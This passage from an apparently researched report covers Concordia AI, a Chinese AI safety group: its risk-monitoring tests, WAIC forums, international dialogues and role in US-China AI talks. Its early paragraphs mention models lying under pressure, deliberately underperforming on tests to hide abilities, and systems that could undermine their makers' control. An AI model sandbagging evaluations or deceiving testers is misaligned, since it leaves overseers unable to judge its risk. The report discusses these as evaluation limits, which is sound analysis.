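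Concordia used honesty as one early warning sign for loss of control, where there is no obvious request for a model to refuse. It reasoned that a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or plans. On its 2025 honesty test, only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% of the models tested scored below 50. But a model could lie under pressure in a test and still be unable to escape anyone's control. A finding that loss-of-control safety has "stagnated" is therefore weaker evidence than a finding about misuse, where the test is closer to the harm.

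Outsiders also have to test the model that the company sells, while the developer can examine versions that haven't yet had safety training and models it hasn't released. The developer is also better placed to notice if a model does badly on purpose, one of the behaviours for which Shanghai AI Laboratory put some models in the yellow zone. A model that hid its abilities would get a low capability score from Concordia and so a low Risk Index, which would understate its risk. The Risk Monitor is more useful for comparing models that took the same tests at the same time than for deciding whether any one of them is safe.

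### Who has adopted the Framework?

A brief search found no company that says it follows the Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses it for testing, but the laboratory is a co-author.

Chinese companies have a good reason to want something like it. The AI companies that signed the voluntary Seoul commitments at the May 2024 summit each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, but none of the Chinese signatories had done so by October 2025. In November, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a later instalment of the review that Ng had helped write, counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, also covers 12 companies, none of them Chinese.

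A Chinese signatory could presumably have adapted the Framework to meet its pledge with little effort. If none did, the reason may be that companies see little benefit in publishing a promise to stop work, particularly when their own government hasn't asked for one. The lack of a Chinese template was probably not the main obstacle.

Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had begun to share more about how it assesses risks, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index is a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on AI risk. Its reviewers still found the industry's disclosures inadequate. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 also resembles the controlled deployment that the Framework prescribes for the yellow zone, though nothing shows that Z.ai had the Framework in mind. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety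 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey for the next edition, and neither did the American company xAI or France's Mistral.

Publishing a framework also doesn't prove good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many of the commitments too vague to verify. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 54%, three times the median. The low scores may partly reflect how new the field is. Tse contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which describes traditional risk management as a useful starting point for frontier AI but says much of the work is unfinished.

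The red zone would be the hardest part for any company to honour, because it would have to halt a valuable product while its competitors carried on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. A Chinese company that adopted the Framework would face the same pressure, and Concordia has no power to make it comply.

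## How does it connect Chinese and foreign researchers, and to what effect?

Concordia AI can bring together people from rival companies and countries, though it can't compel developers to do anything. It has held a safety forum at WAIC in each of the last three years. Its staff also attend official summits and unofficial dialogues, and in 2026 they visited OpenAI.

### The forum in Shanghai

The July 2024 forum had four sessions, on safety research, safety testing, how different countries govern AI, and international cooperation. Each had talks followed by a discussion that a Concordia staff member chaired. An official from the Shanghai city government opened the day. The foreign speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that large American AI companies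 set up.

According to Concordia AI, the panel on research agreed that current methods couldn't ensure that a model was safe. Speakers differed on how much of AI research and development should go to safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, wanted 10%, while Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported a third. Shanghai AI Laboratory promoted its "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should improve at about the same rate. This is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for measuring the two.

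Meserole advised testers to measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model helps someone beyond what they could already find by other means, such as a web search. He also wanted a shared vocabulary, so that people in different countries would mean the same thing by a term like "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).

The last session dealt with China and the United States, whose governments had held their first talks on AI two months earlier. Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, acknowledged that the two governments may have expected different things from those talks. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, argued for "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement". Experts would first compare what works, each country would improve its own systems, and a formal agreement might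 follow. This approach suits an organisation like Concordia because the work can start before the two governments trust each other.

Concordia hosted the forum again in July 2025 and released several reports at WAIC, including one on AI safety in Singapore. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC that year and 15 the year before, so many of the foreigners and Chinese experts who met at Concordia's forum could presumably have met at another one.

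The forum on 19 July 2026 focused on AI agents. Bengio returned and warned that safeguards might not keep up with capabilities, according to Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, told the reporter that regulating the model alone wasn't enough, because an agent also depends on data, tools, permissions and business processes, and a fault in any of them can cause others. Wei Kai, of a government-affiliated think tank that tests models, compared evaluation to a compass for the technology.

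Concordia AI also listed Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, among the participants. The topics included open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Concordia and its partners released several pieces of work at the forum, including a draft report, open for comment, on responding to emergencies caused by frontier AI.

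China's state broadcaster covered the event warmly. Yicai's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) relays its report, which mentions more than 20 experts and five "landmark" results. The coverage suggests that officials are comfortable with the forum, but it gives little information about the quality of the work.

### Summits, dialogues and Singapore

Tse went to the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and in May 2024 Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society organisations at the Seoul summit. In a session for ministers there, he proposed that countries agree on red lines for AI and that an international network keep testing models to detect when a developer anywhere was getting close to one. He also proposed that governments prepare responses in advance, such as requiring more research and human oversight until the developer had shown that the system was safe.

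According to Concordia AI's transcript, Tse told the ministers that red lines were possible and cited five that Bengio and other scientists had agreed on at a recent dialogue in Beijing. In this way, the results of unofficial talks reached governments. Tse also complained that the interim *International AI Safety Report*, which Ng had helped write, covered biology but not chemistry in its section on the misuse of science. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered both, but many other people had commented on the draft, so his complaint may not have been the reason.

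The Beijing meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that senior scientists from China, the United States and Canada have led since 2023. Tse took part in the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, and signed its closing statement, as did Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories called for red lines that others could verify and for research into AI that is safe by design. They also warned that some existing systems could already undermine their makers' attempts to control them. Concordia AI pointed out that earlier statements had mostly described such risks as future ones.

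The same week, Concordia co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres. The participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This makes it easier to be frank, but nearly impossible for outsiders to find out whether anyone changed their mind. Tsinghua CISS, one of the co-hosts, argues that such dialogues are valuable because they reduce misunderstanding, even though they seldom make headlines.

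Singapore is useful to Concordia because it has good relations with both China and the United States. Singapore's chief AI officer, Ruimin He, spoke at the 2024 forum and recommended safety tests that work across borders. He was also a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, along with two of the forum's Chinese speakers. Tse meets some of the forum's speakers abroad. He sat on a panel on advanced AI with two of them, Zhang and Meserole, and a European Commission adviser, according to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*.

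### CnAISDA

Foreign governments that want an official Chinese partner on AI safety are more likely to look to CnAISDA than to Concordia AI. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. They attended the Bletchley summit and signed international statements, which helped make the subject respectable in Chinese policy, although economic growth still came first.

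In July 2025, CnAISDA ran WAIC's first plenary session on safety. An official from China's main economic planning agency said there that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI took this as the first public confirmation of that support by an official. The session also produced a new version of a set of voluntary safety commitments, signed by 22 companies, up from 17. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" without defining those fields.

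There is no sign of a formal link between CnAISDA and Concordia. Concordia usually mentions its part in an event and claimed none in the plenary, but this is weak evidence. The two certainly draw on the same small group of experts. Xue, for instance, has spoken for both.

### The 2026 visit to the United States

In autumn 2026 a Concordia delegation that included Tse and Ng visited the United States. Most public information about the trip comes from a Politico report of 18 November, which Maxwell (2026) summarised for a San Francisco news site in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area*. In October the delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, and took part in events around the UN General Assembly.

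Tse and Ng told Politico that the discussions were about Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of increasingly powerful AI. According to Ng, the Americans mainly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Maxwell reports no answer to either question, and Ng could describe what Chinese researchers think but not make commitments for the Chinese government.

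The visit came at a difficult time. In November the United States and nine allies signed an agreement to protect the AI supply chain against China, and the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Contact had also become harder in the other direction. In July Chinese technology firms refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress, which observers took as a sign of Beijing's growing caution (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

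Politico also reported that Google DeepMind had taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted, and that Anthropic did not respond to the publication's questions. A brief search found no public reaction to the visit from officials or critics in either country.

### Tse's case to Americans

Tse had already made his case to the American public in a 2025 Time magazine article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He attacked an argument he considered common in Washington and the technology industry, that because China doesn't care about AI safety, the United States can't risk caring about it either.

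He had several examples. Xi had warned of "unprecedented" risks that April at a study session for the party's top leaders, which he chaired. The national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required safety assessments before companies released generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules.

This shows that China regulates AI, but it is less convincing about frontier AI. The binding rules deal mostly with content, data and children, and a product can break them without being dangerous in the way that worries Tse. Even so, an American who opposes all regulation for fear of falling behind has to explain how China competes despite having so much of it.

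Introducing his interview with Tse on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz recalled hearing at a conference in Berkeley both that China doesn't care about safety and that it will never slow down. Tse's examples mainly answer the first claim. The second is a harder version of the American argument, because a government can care about safety and still want to go as fast as possible. Tse himself quoted a senior Chinese official, Ding Xuexiang, who recommended safety as a way to go faster, saying that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence.

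Labenz added his own argument against the second claim, which was that China had recently declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips. He thought a country racing as hard as it could would take every chip it could get. But a country might also refuse the chips to build up its own chip industry.

The September 2026 dispute over pacing supports the harder version. In July, employees of American AI companies had asked Washington to help pace AI development. Hajdari (2026) observed in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that China had meanwhile been catching up with the American laboratories, setting up its own international governance body and backing open-source models. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American proposals as "fearmongering", which gave no support to the idea that Beijing would join a slowdown. But the plan came from China's main competitor, and Beijing might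 respond differently to one it had helped write.

Tse's practical proposals are more modest than a slowdown. In the interview he discussed shared red lines, common methods of managing risk, and plans for emergencies. The two governments have since begun to act on emergency planning.

### The governments' own talks

The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly, and there was no second round for two years. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

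Trump visited China in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* called this a possible route to "more substantive breakthroughs". Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, was less hopeful in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. He warned that past talks had turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues. He added that trust was low on both sides and that Chinese state media were accusing the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

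On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), so the talks avoided one of the main problems of 2024. Xi then visited Washington, and by the end of the visit the two sides had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Meanwhile, Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

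The agreement is progress after a two-year gap, and it fits Tse's view that the two countries can cooperate on emergencies. But an incident channel doesn't limit what either country can build, as red lines would. Red lines would also require a way for each country to check that the other was respecting them.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts that talking can achieve much more. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The Carnegie Endowment agrees that self-interest will drive both governments and that the most important decisions will be domestic. But it thinks contact can still help each country make its own systems safer and learn what precautions the other is taking,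 which may reduce the pressure to race. Concordia can help with both, but can do very little about export controls.

### How much influence does it have?

Concordia has reached influential people. Tse spoke to ministers in Seoul, the delegation spoke to OpenAI's staff in San Francisco, and scientists and officials from several countries keep coming to Concordia's forum. Much of the evidence for this comes from Concordia's own newsletter, but Chinese state media covered the 2026 forum and Politico covered the American visit. Concordia's staff also helped write the *International AI Safety Report* and the Framework.

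Concordia's research affects how outsiders discuss AI safety in China. A 2026 opinion column in Jewish World Review cited its annual report for the claim that Chinese concern had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. The column also cited the roughly 60% rise in monthly safety papers, and concluded that the challenge was no longer to convince China to take the risks seriously. A count of papers is limited evidence for that conclusion. Journalists also go to Tse directly. Sixth Tone quoted him from WAIC 2026 on the growing Chinese discussion of threats to critical infrastructure.

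It is much harder to show that Concordia has changed a government's policy. Even for the incident channel, nothing shows that either government got the idea from Concordia. Tse called for response protocols in 2024, Concordia co-hosted the workshop on crisis coordination in 2025, and the two governments agreed on the channel two months after Concordia released its draft report on emergencies. But Bessent proposed the channel, and Concordia was one of many groups promoting a fairly obvious idea. China's emergency plan already covered AI, and a plan released at WAIC in 2025 had called for countries to share information about threats.

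People who value Concordia's position can point out that few organisations have the access both to sit on a Chinese standards committee and to brief OpenAI. An American researcher who wants to know what a Chinese laboratory thinks about loss of control may have few better people to ask. The Carnegie Endowment evidently finds Concordia useful, since Carnegie staff have spoken at the forum and Carnegie co-hosted the workshop. Those ties also mean that Carnegie isn't fully detached when it judges Concordia's importance.

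Concordia's access also gives it good reason to avoid seriously offending Chinese officials in public, since they could exclude it from committees or prevent it from holding its forum. It does criticise Chinese policy, usually for being vague. For example, it wrote that nobody had identified a government body to carry out the 2025 plan, and that Chinese companies' safety disclosures were too generic to reveal much. Such criticism is useful and fairly safe. It would be riskier for Concordia to tell foreigners that official promises were insincere or that political censorship was hindering safety work.

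The American trip suggests that the limits are not very tight. Tse and Ng discussed a coordinated slowdown with Americans and told a reporter they had done so, all within about two months of their own foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark. Maxwell does not report them saying that Beijing was wrong. Concordia may be blunter when it advises Chinese officials in private, but outsiders cannot check.
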